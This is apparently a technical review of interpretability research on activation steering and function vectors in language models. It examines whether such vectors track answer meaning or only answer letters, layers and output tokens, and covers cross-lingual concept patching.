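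A steering vector's average performance on one test is weak evidence of its direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. Some ended in an answer, while others used instructions or worked examples and stopped before the answer. On 36 datasets, all seven types steered Llama-2-7B-Chat about equally well, and about a third of the test samples moved the wrong way. Yet the cosine similarities between vectors built from the same samples with different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

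### One remapped item

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran a much more thorough frozen test of such vectors. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The prompt describes the scenario, lists A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, and ends with "Answer:".

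The vector from taboo to expected is the average difference in last-position activations between paired scenarios with the same setting and behaviour. The vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected were built the same way. The prompt ends just before the model writes its chosen letter, whereas in the original CAA the prompt includes the letter. Each letter kept the same meaning throughout, so "expected" was always C. A vector towards "expected" may therefore favour the category, the letter C or the third row of the list.

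Now take the frozen taboo-to-expected vector and change the list:

| Displayed row | Letter | Meaning now | Meaning when the vector was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | normal | expected |
| 2 | A | expected | taboo |
| 3 | B | taboo | normal |

If the vector follows meaning, it raises A over B, because A now means "expected" and B means "taboo". If it follows the original letters, it raises C over A. If it follows the displayed rows, it raises B over C, because B is now in the third row, where "expected" used to be, and C is in the first, where "taboo" used to be.

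If adding the vector raises the score of C by 2, lowers that of A by 2 and leaves B unchanged, the change is +4 for the original letters, −2 for the meaning and −2 for the rows. On the original list, the same changes would count as +4 towards "expected".

Gao and colleagues also used the labels X, Y, Z and 1, 2, 3, so they use "index" to mean a label's place in its own set. C, Z and 3 all have index 3, wherever they appear in the list.

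### What happened when the letters changed meaning

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They multiplied the vector by 0.8 and added it once, at the last position, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They fixed these choices before trying any new assignment of letters. The table gives the average change in the logit difference over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

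| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect at the original index | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effect at the original index stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In two of the five new assignments, the vector pushed the model, on average, away from the category it was built to favour.

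The six rows also give a rough estimate of how much of the original 4.63 came from the letters and how much from the meaning. Over all six assignments, every letter stands for every category equally often, so an effect that depended only on the letters would average zero on the meaning, and one that depended only on the meaning would average zero at the original index. The averages are about 3.6 at the index and 1.0 on the meaning, which add up to almost exactly the effect with the original letters. So about four-fifths of the apparent success came from the letters (or their rows, which did not change in this test) and about a fifth from the meaning.

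A frozen test with new words would have given a very different impression. Gao and colleagues also asked for the answer in the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and in invented words, with "dax" for taboo, "blicket" for normal and "wug" for expected. They divided each average effect by its spread across pairs. The result was 4.94 with the original letters, 5.49 with the category words and 4.71 with the invented words, but 0.00 when A and C exchanged meanings. A researcher who tried only the new words could have concluded that the vector represented social norms. (The prompt introduced "dax", "blicket" and "wug" in the original order, so a preference for the third item could explain some of that result.)

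### Rows, letters and meaning in 108 conditions

To separate the effects of letters from those of rows, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments of meaning with six row orders and three label sets, giving 108 conditions for each vector and pair. They first asked each model which label meant which category, and kept the 62 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and label set in which the model answered well enough. The effects below are averages over the remaining conditions, without subtracting the effects of random vectors.

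| Model | Meaning | Original index | Original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index mattered more than the row in every model, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen. The row had little effect in the three models other than Qwen.

The unsteered models classified only 47 to 51 per cent of the scenarios correctly, where guessing would give 33. This weak performance does not seem to fully explain why the vectors followed letters. When the researchers kept only pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments of A, B and C, the index still had an average effect of 1.46, 0.43 more than the effect on the meaning.

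### The layer that looks best

Gao and colleagues then built vectors at four depths and scaled them to the same length. This time they measured the difference in probability between two answers, so these figures are not comparable with the logit differences above. The last two columns are averages over the five new assignments.

| Depth | Gain with the original letters | Original index, letters reassigned | Meaning, letters reassigned |
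|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Halfway through the network, the vector's effect depended more on an answer's meaning than on its index. At 75 per cent depth, the effect depended on the index, and the vector no longer shifted answers towards the intended meaning. The gain with the original letters was largest at 75 per cent depth, so a researcher who chose the layer by that gain would have chosen a worse vector for other answer formats.

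This agrees with the evidence from earlier sections that late layers at the last position hold the answer word. The change happened earlier in Llama and Mistral, where the index was already ahead at 62.5 per cent depth. At 75 per cent it was ahead in all four models, including Qwen, so Qwen's preference for meaning in the 108 conditions must depend on the other label sets or row orders.

The position the researchers took the vector from mattered even more. When they took it from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, and added it at the usual place, the effect at the original index fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Scaling the vector up to the usual length did not restore the effect. Adding it at the end of the scenario, where it came from, had no effect either.

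The effect on the meaning at the earlier position was also close to zero (0.007), so that position does not offer a cleaner vector for meaning. The model may already have computed something about the norm without representing it in a form that this intervention can use.

### The small part that moves the letters

To see which part of a vector affects the letter logits, Gao and colleagues computed the gradients of the logit differences between letters with respect to the last-position activation at the chosen layer. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured more than 90 per cent of these gradients across many prompts.

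They then split each steering vector into a part within these directions and a remainder. The part within them had 15.4 per cent of the squared norm, so it was about 39 per cent as long as the full vector. Adding this part alone kept 96.3 per cent of the effect at the original index. The remainder had 84.6 per cent of the squared norm but 1.0 per cent of the effect, and scaling it up to the full vector's length made almost no difference.

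As the previous section's formula shows, a small change to an activation affects a logit difference only through its component along the gradient. The researchers chose directions that contain nearly all of the gradients, so the part of the vector in those directions had to produce nearly all of the effect. The same is true of the effect on the meaning, which is also a logit difference between letters. The rest of the vector may therefore still contain information about social norms, even though it moved neither logit difference.

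The 15.4 per cent is more informative, because a random vector would have well under 1 per cent of its squared norm in so few directions out of several thousand. The steering vector was not trained to change letter scores, yet a substantial part of it lies in the directions to which those scores are most sensitive. One would expect this if the averages contain activity that prepares the model to write C or A.

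The researchers built a simpler vector by averaging the gradients for the letters that had stood for the target and source categories, then scaling the result to the length of the steering vector. At the original index, this vector had 1.94 times the steering vector's effect, and the difference between the two letters' unembedding rows had 0.71 times the effect. Neither vector uses the contrast between taboo and expected scenarios, so a vector can produce a gain with the original letters without containing information about norms.

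### A vector can carry over to new labels and still miss the meaning

If the vectors only raised C over A, there would be no reason for them to raise Z over X or 3 over 1. But they did, though less strongly. These are the effects at the original index, averaged over assignments and row orders:

| Model | A, B, C | X, Y, Z | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.66 | 1.55 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.68 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
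| Gemma-2-9B | 3.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Llama's effects were 0.29 with the labels X, Y and Z, and 0.08 with digits. Part of each vector seems to favour whichever label comes third in its set. A preference for the third row doesn't explain the results, because the row order varied.

The letter-sensitive part found with A, B and C also accounted for most of this effect. Among assignments that a model understood with all three sets of labels, this part produced 95.0 per cent of the full vector's effect with X, Y and Z, and 83.3 per cent with digits. However, the full vector's effect itself fell from 2.94 with A, B and C to 1.45 with X, Y and Z, and 0.39 with digits.

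Across the 108 conditions, three of the four models followed the index more than the meaning. Testing the frozen vector on a list with X = taboo, Y = normal and Z = expected would not have revealed this, because the vector would have raised Z over X, as if the category had transferred to new output tokens. New labels are a good test only if the researcher also changes which label stands for which meaning.

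The vector has passed a partial test of a family claim, one of the three claims from the first section. However, the family consists of the labels C, Z and 3, not words that mean "expected". Gao and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of an abstract variable for the index. The labels may share some features late in the network, or the vector may act on heads that select letters, like those in Chinchilla, which also responded more weakly to unfamiliar labels.

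### Exceptions to the pattern

As with CAA, the preference for letters also appeared in a method modelled on inference-time intervention (ITI), which uses probes to choose attention heads and then adds a vector to their outputs. Gao and colleagues built the intervention on NormBank and kept the three models in which it raised the intended answer on the original list, where its effect was 7.54. After they reassigned the letters, the effect at the original index stayed between 6.26 and 7.34, while the effect on the meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

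Other tasks gave less uniform results. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over four models, the original index had a larger effect than the meaning under all five new assignments of A, B and C. In Qwen, however, the meaning again had the larger effect, this time under every new assignment. Qwen's accuracy on the task was 61 to 83 per cent, while Mistral's was only 36 to 45. Differences in accuracy can't fully explain the results, because the index had the greatest advantage over the meaning in Gemma, which scored 64 to 67 per cent.

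The average pattern was reversed on Social Chemistry 101, which classifies actions as bad, ok or good. On average, the vectors moved the right meaning under all five new assignments, with effects from 0.067 to 0.196 on a probability scale, and the effect for the index was smaller each time. Under a given assignment, though, up to two of the four models showed a larger effect for the index.

This difference may have more to do with the layer than with the task. For Social Chemistry, the researchers used middle layers in three of the four models, such as layer 16 instead of layer 23 in Llama. NormBank vectors from middle layers also followed meaning more than index. The two experiments also differed in steering strength, prompts and choice of pairs, so a fair comparison would need to run both tasks at the same layers.

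### Averaging over all six assignments

If the letter comes from how the vector was built, building it differently should help. Gao and colleagues built a NormBank vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six vectors and scaled the result to the original length. C stands for each category equally often across the six assignments, so averaging should cancel a fixed preference for C and keep anything tied to the category.

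They repeated the 108 conditions with the averaged vector. The numbers below are the effect at the original index minus the effect on the meaning, so a negative number means the effect on the meaning was larger.

| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

On the original list, the averaged vector had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. The 1.26 is close to the 1.0 attributed to meaning in the rough estimate above, especially since the researchers had to lengthen the average by about a third. When the models answered with the category words, the averaged vector had the larger effect, 3.91 compared with 2.85. Vectors are usually judged by their success on the list used to build them, and by that measure the better vector would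 have looked much worse.

An effect that follows the word "expected" does not necessarily reflect a judgement that something is expected. In another control, the researchers built a vector from prompts that named a category but described no scenario. It raised the right category words by 2.62, almost as much as the original steering vector, but had little effect in the other answer formats. A large effect on the category words may therefore come in large part from the words themselves.

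The two vectors also did not help the models tell scenarios apart. Gao and colleagues measured how often a model favoured the higher category more for the higher scenario of a pair, such as the chef, than for the lower one, the engineer. Compared with random vectors, both steering vectors lowered this rate by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in every answer format. This is not very surprising, because a fixed vector pushes both scenarios towards "expected", but it limits what "steering the judgement" can mean.

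### From letters to written answers

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on open questions, which have no answer letters, and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour. In the smaller Llama 2, the average sycophancy rating was 0.26 with the sycophancy vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added. The average refusal rating barely changed, at 4.60 with the refusal vector subtracted and 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added.

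Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment for three behaviours, with three language models as judges. Human raters scored 180 of the 918 answers without knowing which were steered, and their scores agreed closely with the judges'. The first two columns of numbers show changes in the logit difference between A and B, and the last two show changes on a rating scale from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | A/B, 7B | A/B, 13B | Free text, 7B | Free text, 13B |
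|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 | 3.81 | 0.29 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 | 3.76 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | 1.74 | 0.49 |

The refusal vector had a large effect on the answer letters, but the judges could not reliably detect any effect in the text. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern, most clearly in the smaller model. A researcher who tested only A/B questions would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector.

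A preference for one letter doesn't explain the refusal result. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two options, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94 to 110 per cent of their effect. These vectors come from CAA's own questions, where the matching answer is not tied to one letter, and they passed a test that the NormBank vectors failed. But choosing the option that describes a refusal is different from refusing, and a vector can influence one without influencing the other.

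*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a similar split with newer models. Steering for sycophancy carried over from multiple choice to free text, where the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering did not raise it (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

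Building vectors from free text avoids the letters, but leaves no single answer token at which to take the activation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers taking it at the last position before the response, at the last token of the response, or as an average over all the response's tokens. Most evaluations still use multiple choice, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

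### When A/B vectors work best

A study of moral judgement seems to support the opposite conclusion. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave models dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which breaks a moral rule. They then changed the scenario in a way that makes people more willing to break the rule, for example by replacing hostages with the reader's own family. Other changes spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the victims' suffering vividly.

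For each kind of change to a scenario, the researchers built a steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by averaging the difference between the activations for the changed and original scenarios at the last position of the prompt. They gave more weight to scenarios where the change made the model more likely to break the rule. They asked for the answer in three formats: choosing A or B, answering a comparison question with a single token, or repeating the preferred action in words.

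Vectors built only from the A/B format gave better control than vectors built from either of the other formats or from several formats together. This surprised Sauter and Schirmer, who had expected a mixture of formats to generalise better. When they tested the best vectors on all three formats, each unit of steering strength changed the scenario's effect on the probability of breaking the rule by about 2 percentage points. Across the strengths they tried, from −5 to 5, the total change was roughly 17 to 26 points.

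They suggest that the A/B format simply gives a cleaner signal. Its difference vectors agreed more with one another across scenarios than those of the other formats, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.13 to 0.20. For the same scenario, the A/B difference had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.50 with the difference from the format in which the model repeats the action, which is some evidence that the vectors share a component even though the answers are very different.

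These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because the two studies built their vectors from different comparisons. In NormBank, the two sides of each comparison called for different letters, and the two letters were always the same, so the letter was part of the difference. Sauter and Schirmer compared two versions of a scenario with the same question and options. Their vector could still include a difference between letters if the changed scenarios made the model switch mostly to B. But they tested both orders of the actions, so a fixed preference for B would help in one order and hurt in the other, and could not by itself explain the average effect.

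Sauter and Schirmer also intervened differently. They took their vectors from around the middle of the network, where Gao and colleagues found that meaning had more influence, and added them at every token. This worked much better than adding them only at the end of the prompt. A vector added throughout the scenario can change how the model processes it, while one added late at the last position mostly changes what the model is about to write.

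I think the most important of these differences is how the vector is built. In NormBank, averaging over the six assignments greatly reduced the influence of letters, even though the researchers kept the same late layer and last position. Depth clearly matters too, since changing it changed what the vectors followed even when they were built the same way. Nobody has tested how much adding the vector at every token contributes.

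Sauter and Schirmer's result is also too narrow to support a general recommendation of A/B prompts. It comes from one model and 32 held-out scenarios, and Braun and colleagues found no clearly best type of prompt in their comparison. A direct check would be to build the moral vector twice, once with the rule-breaking action always labelled B and once with it labelled A and B equally often, and then apply both versions to answers written out in words.

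## Task vectors and answers in other languages

Most of the experiments so far measured two or three answer words at a time, but some interventions have to produce dozens of different words to succeed. For example, a vector that makes a model name the capital of any country has to lead to "Paris" after "France" and "Lima" after "Peru". Raising the score of one word would not be enough, but raising the scores of all capital cities might be, if the model can then pick the right one. Translation prompts can change the vocabulary even more, because the same meaning needs a different word in each language.

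### How to extract a function vector

If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and then a new word, a language model will usually continue with the new word's opposite, even though the prompt doesn't name the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the last position in the prompt.

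They first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, which makes the task hard to infer, and reran the model with that average in place of one head's output. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the 10 heads out of 448 that scored highest on average over many tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

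$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. The choice of heads does depend on the scores of output tokens. But the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt and from task to task, so a head that always raised the same word would not score well.

The researchers tested each vector by adding it about a third of the way through the network, at the last position of a prompt without examples. The six tasks were opposites, capital letters, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals. On questions that each model answers correctly after ten examples, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 1.5 per cent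 of cases without the vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

A function vector might only make the typical answers to its task more likely. Todd and colleagues decoded function vectors by passing them directly through the unembedding. For several tasks, the top tokens were possible answers, such as capital cities or plural nouns.

They then trained new vectors to decode to the same words. One version matched the original's probabilities for only its top 100 tokens, and another matched them for all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Both matched almost perfectly. If a vector's effect depended only on the words it decodes to, the rebuilt vectors should have worked as well as the originals. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on prompts without examples.

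| Task | Top decoded tokens | Original | Top 100 tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong" | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capital letters | "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter" | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital cities | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | nonsense | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | "received", "changed", "killed" | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
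| Plural | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

For four of the six tasks, a vector that favoured the right 100 words was almost useless. But for capital cities, it gave about 70 per cent of the original accuracy, although the result varied a lot between runs. This suggests that much of the original capital-cities vector's effect may come from a general boost to the right family of words.

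The remaining shortfall in the last column is harder to interpret, because it may come from small errors in the match, especially for improbable tokens, which hardly affect the training loss. A vector has only a few thousand entries, so 50,000 token scores determine its direction almost completely, and a perfect match would have returned nearly the original vector, perhaps with a different length. Todd and colleagues take the shortfall as evidence that function vectors contain something beyond their effect on the vocabulary, but it is safer to conclude only that a vector's most likely words do not explain how it works.

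The layer results also suggest that function vectors do more than raise the scores of answer words. Function vectors have large effects when added in early or middle layers and almost none in the last ones. A vector that only raised those scores should also work near the end, because the residual stream carries it straight to the unembedding. The steering vectors built from answer letters showed the opposite pattern, with their largest gain three-quarters of the way through the network.

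### Opposites and other two-way tasks

Todd and colleagues also use opposites to argue that a function vector does more than add a fixed offset to a word's vector. If adding an offset $v$ turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then $2v=0$, so $v$ would be zero and change nothing. Yet one function vector makes the model give opposites in both directions, so it must trigger further computation that depends on the input word.

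This rules out a fixed offset, but opposites are an unusually easy two-way task. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied task vectors, which are closely related to function vectors. A task vector is the whole activation at the last position of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the last position of a new prompt. Dong and colleagues propose that it acts like a single worked example, a weighted mixture of the original ones.

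In the simplified transformers they analyse, one example gives the model a very limited rule. It multiplies the input word's vector $x$ by a matrix of the form $W=ab^{\top}$ to get the answer $y$. A two-way task needs both $y=Wx$ and $x=Wy$, and then

$$x=W(Wx)=(b\cdot a)\,Wx=(b\cdot a)\,y.$$

The same steps starting from $y$ give $y=(b\cdot a)\,x$, so $b\cdot a$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks the rule can perform are copying a word and reversing the sign of its vector. Mapping words to their opposites would fit if the model represents opposites roughly as negatives of each other.

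Dong and colleagues checked this in Llama-7B by mixing each task with its reverse in the same prompt. For example, the model had to turn small letters into capitals and capitals into small letters. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Forward only, task vector | Reverse only, task vector | Both, task vector | Both, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
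| "go" and "going" | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| English and Spanish | 88 | 75 | 43 | 64 |
| Opposites | | | 73 | 83 |

With letters, the model given the task vector produced the right letter but got the case wrong about half the time. A vector can evidently make the model answer in uppercase or in lowercase, but not in the opposite case from the input. This suggests that a task vector partly specifies the set of answers to choose from, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

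Dong and colleagues' account also explains why task vectors often decode to output words. If the vector is a mixture of the examples, it includes a mixture of their answers, which the unembedding converts to words. On this view, "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" come from the examples. They derived this for models with simplified attention, and note that the effect is particularly prominent in GPT-J. The account does not explain why the vector for French decoded to nonsense.

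### Accurate vectors that decode to nonsense

Newer models produce far more nonsense. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a vector from each template and applied it to the other seven, giving 56 transfers per task in each model and 4,032 in all. These vectors are simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. Each is the mean activation over prompts with worked examples minus the mean over the same prompts without them.

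Most vectors worked about as well on other templates as on their own. In the base version of Llama, accuracy on opposites was 73.8 per cent on the same template and 74.4 per cent on the others. The largest drop in that model was for Spanish translations, from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent.

The vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish reached accuracies above 90 per cent in some models but decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Depending on the model, only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in its task. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers.

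That may be true, but the decoded tokens are weak evidence for it. The vectors often worked best in early layers, and decoding a vector shows only its direct effect on the scores, not its effect through later layers. Those layers could still turn a vector that decodes to nonsense into a general boost for past-tense verbs.

In Mistral, the answers can be decoded after steering with the task vector. When the instruction-tuned Mistral was asked for the colour of an object, the right colour was among the top ten decoded tokens at the best layer in 1.2 per cent of cases without the vector and 91.8 per cent with it. Llama and Gemma showed almost no such change on the tasks where decoding had failed before steering, although the vectors steered those models successfully too.

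Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the correct answer was rarely among the top ten decoded tokens at any layer. Another count in the same paper gives 14. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten. For colours, the probe found the answer among its top ten guesses more than 80 per cent of the time in every model, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them.

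The templates also name the task, so the vectors have less information to supply. Llama's base model gave the right past tense in 50 per cent of cases without a vector and 89 per cent with one. For capital cities the improvement was larger, from 8 to 66.5 per cent. But even that improvement may come partly from the vector making the model answer at once instead of continuing the sentence some other way.

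The main limit here is that Nadaf's 4,032 transfers don't show whether a vector would still work if the same judgement required different words. Nadaf changed the wording of the prompt, and the answers varied within each task, but each input kept the same answer, so the answer for "France" was always "Paris".

### "Last instead of first" with new answers

An experiment by Todd and colleagues on adding vectors comes closer to such a test. Given a list of countries, a model can repeat the first item, repeat the last item, or name the capital of the first. The researchers extracted a function vector for each of these tasks from GPT-J and combined them:

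$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last item}}-v_{\text{first item}}.$$

The difference between the last two vectors should contain something like "last instead of first". It comes from prompts whose answers are items on the list, and using it in the sum tests whether it also works on prompts whose answers are capitals.

With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent using a vector extracted directly from examples of that task and 32 per cent using ten worked examples in the prompt. Combining vectors also worked for capitalising the last word (76 per cent), but almost always failed for translating it into French (6 per cent) or giving its opposite (7 per cent). These failures may not be due to the new answer words, because directly extracted vectors also did badly on both tasks, at 16 and 2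 per cent.

So the instruction to choose the last item can carry over to a different set of answers, at least when the model handles the combined task well. The test reuses only one component of the vector unchanged. The remaining component, from the task of naming capitals, still comes from prompts with capitals as answers.

### Do examples set a task or a form of answer?

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) changed the answer words while keeping the judgement the same. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of one task and replaced the activations at all the example tokens with average activations from another task's examples. They counted a transfer when the model gave the answer the other task required.

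The best results came from layer 8 of 28. Bringing in examples of capitalisation made the model capitalise the new word, instead of repeating it, in 96 per cent of cases. Replacing only the tokens of the example answers was nearly as effective (94 per cent), but replacing only the inputs had no effect. But across all 56 ordered pairs of eight tasks, the average was 16.7 per cent, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. One of those seven is easy to explain, because it brings capitalisation into prompts about doubling numbers, where the capitalised form of "5" is still "5".

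Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples set up a template for the output's form, distributed over the answer tokens, rather than an abstract task. Their main evidence is that transfers failed between versions of the same task with different formats. The transfer rate was 0 per cent between counting a word's letters in digits ("5") and in words ("five"), and between capitalising a word with and without a full stop after it. However, it was 90 per cent between repeating a word with and without a comma between the copies.

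They also classified words by sentiment with different labels:

| Labels in the imported examples | Labels in the prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", "negative" | "good", "bad" | 100% |
| "good", "bad" | "positive", "negative" | 95% |
| "positive", "negative" | "+", "−" | 55% |
| "+", "−" | "positive", "negative" | 25% |

The first two rows are evidence against Cheng and Zhang's interpretation that the model has a template for sentiment separate from the particular label words. They count an answer as a transfer only if it is correct for the imported task, so a transfer in the first row means that the model output "positive" or "negative" in a prompt whose examples used "good" and "bad". The imported activations must have carried information about their label words, because an abstract idea of sentiment alone would not have led the model to output "positive" rather than "good".

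The same problem affects the failures. Two prompts that ask for the number of letters share the same abstract task, whether the answer is "5" or "five", so importing an instruction to count letters would change nothing and would be scored as no transfer. The 0 per cent rate shows that the digit format did not carry over, but it is weak evidence about whether the model represents counting in general.

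Despite the paper's title, its results don't contradict those on function vectors. The reported single-position tests cover the last token of the examples, a separator and the first token of the new question, but function vectors act at the last token of the prompt, after the model has gathered information from all the examples.

### Moving a concept between translations

Translation changes the answer words much more than a new set of labels does. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B five words with their translations and a sixth word to translate, such as "cloud" from English into French.

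For each meaning, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so their measurement does not depend on a single output word. For the meaning "shop" in French, "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted. They also made sure that the token sets they compared did not overlap.

In their first experiment, one prompt translated a word from German into Italian and the other translated a different word from French into Chinese. Suppose the words mean "book" and "lemon". The researchers copied the whole activation at the last position from the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

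| Layers | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") |

Neither prompt calls for "limone". The patch in the middle layers changed the output language but not the concept, so the model produced the Italian word for the concept in the patched prompt. The multiple-choice benchmark MIB used the same kind of evidence when it changed an answer's position and the model then produced a new label.

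Two explanations fit this pattern. The model may represent a concept independently of any language and convert it into a word at the end. Or it may map a French word directly to an Italian one once the output language is settled, without using such a concept.

Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the intervention to the last token of the word to be translated. They collected its activations from several prompts that translate "book" from different languages, averaged them, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, at one layer and all later ones. When the patch began in any of the first 16 layers, the model tended to write the Chinese word for "book", and averaging over languages even improved the translations. If every language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a mixture that the model could not use. When the patch began later, the model translated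 the prompt's original word, "lemon", presumably because information about that word had already reached the last position.

These experiments give much stronger evidence than those with function vectors for a variable that does not depend on particular output words. The researchers trained no subspace or vector, so the result can't come from fitting the answer tokens. The concept comes from one set of prompts and the output language from another. The finding also held in six more models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B. In another experiment, a model wrote a definition of the concept from the averaged activation, and a definition requires quite different words from a translation.

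Averaging is a limited test because it cancels whatever differs between languages, including noise. The result shows that the languages share a usable part of the representation, but each language may have other parts that the average removes. The concepts are also single words with dictionary translations, a narrower range than judgements such as whether a review is favourable.

The order of the steps also doesn't seem to be general. Dumas and colleagues point to a parallel study of factual questions in which the concept appeared at the last position earlier than the language did. A researcher who wants to move the concept but not the language would need to find the right layer again for each kind of task.

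### English inside the shared representation

A representation shared by many languages can still be biased towards one of them. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, when models process languages other than English, their intermediate activations decode to English words before words in the target language. The shared representation may simply lie close to the most common output word, as with Olmo's early preference for A and B in lists labelled C and D.

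In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages to examine the role of the dominant language. They decomposed the models' computations into features, much as a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation. The models used very similar features for different languages, and language-specific processing appeared in the later layers. Models trained without any English had the same shared structure, so a shared representation can form without English text. A model trained mostly on English may still place its concepts near English words.

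In the final layers, the choice of language depended partly on a small set of frequently active features. Intervening on them could change the language of many answers without changing their meaning. A researcher who measured only English words might wrongly conclude that the model had lost a concept.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic used features of this kind to study a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a blog post about the company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Willison (2025) notes that the model uses similar circuits when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The correct answers have little in common as tokens.

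The researchers then swapped features to change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word it applies to (from "small" to "hot"), or the output language. If the features for "hot" are shared between languages, swapping them in for "small" should produce "cold" in the English prompt and "froid" in the French one. A direction that raised only the score of "cold" would not produce "froid".

In a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324 writes that all three kinds of swap worked well. ht0324 adds that language-specific features are often near the input or output, while features shared across languages are often in the middle layers. Haiku had more shared features than smaller models did.

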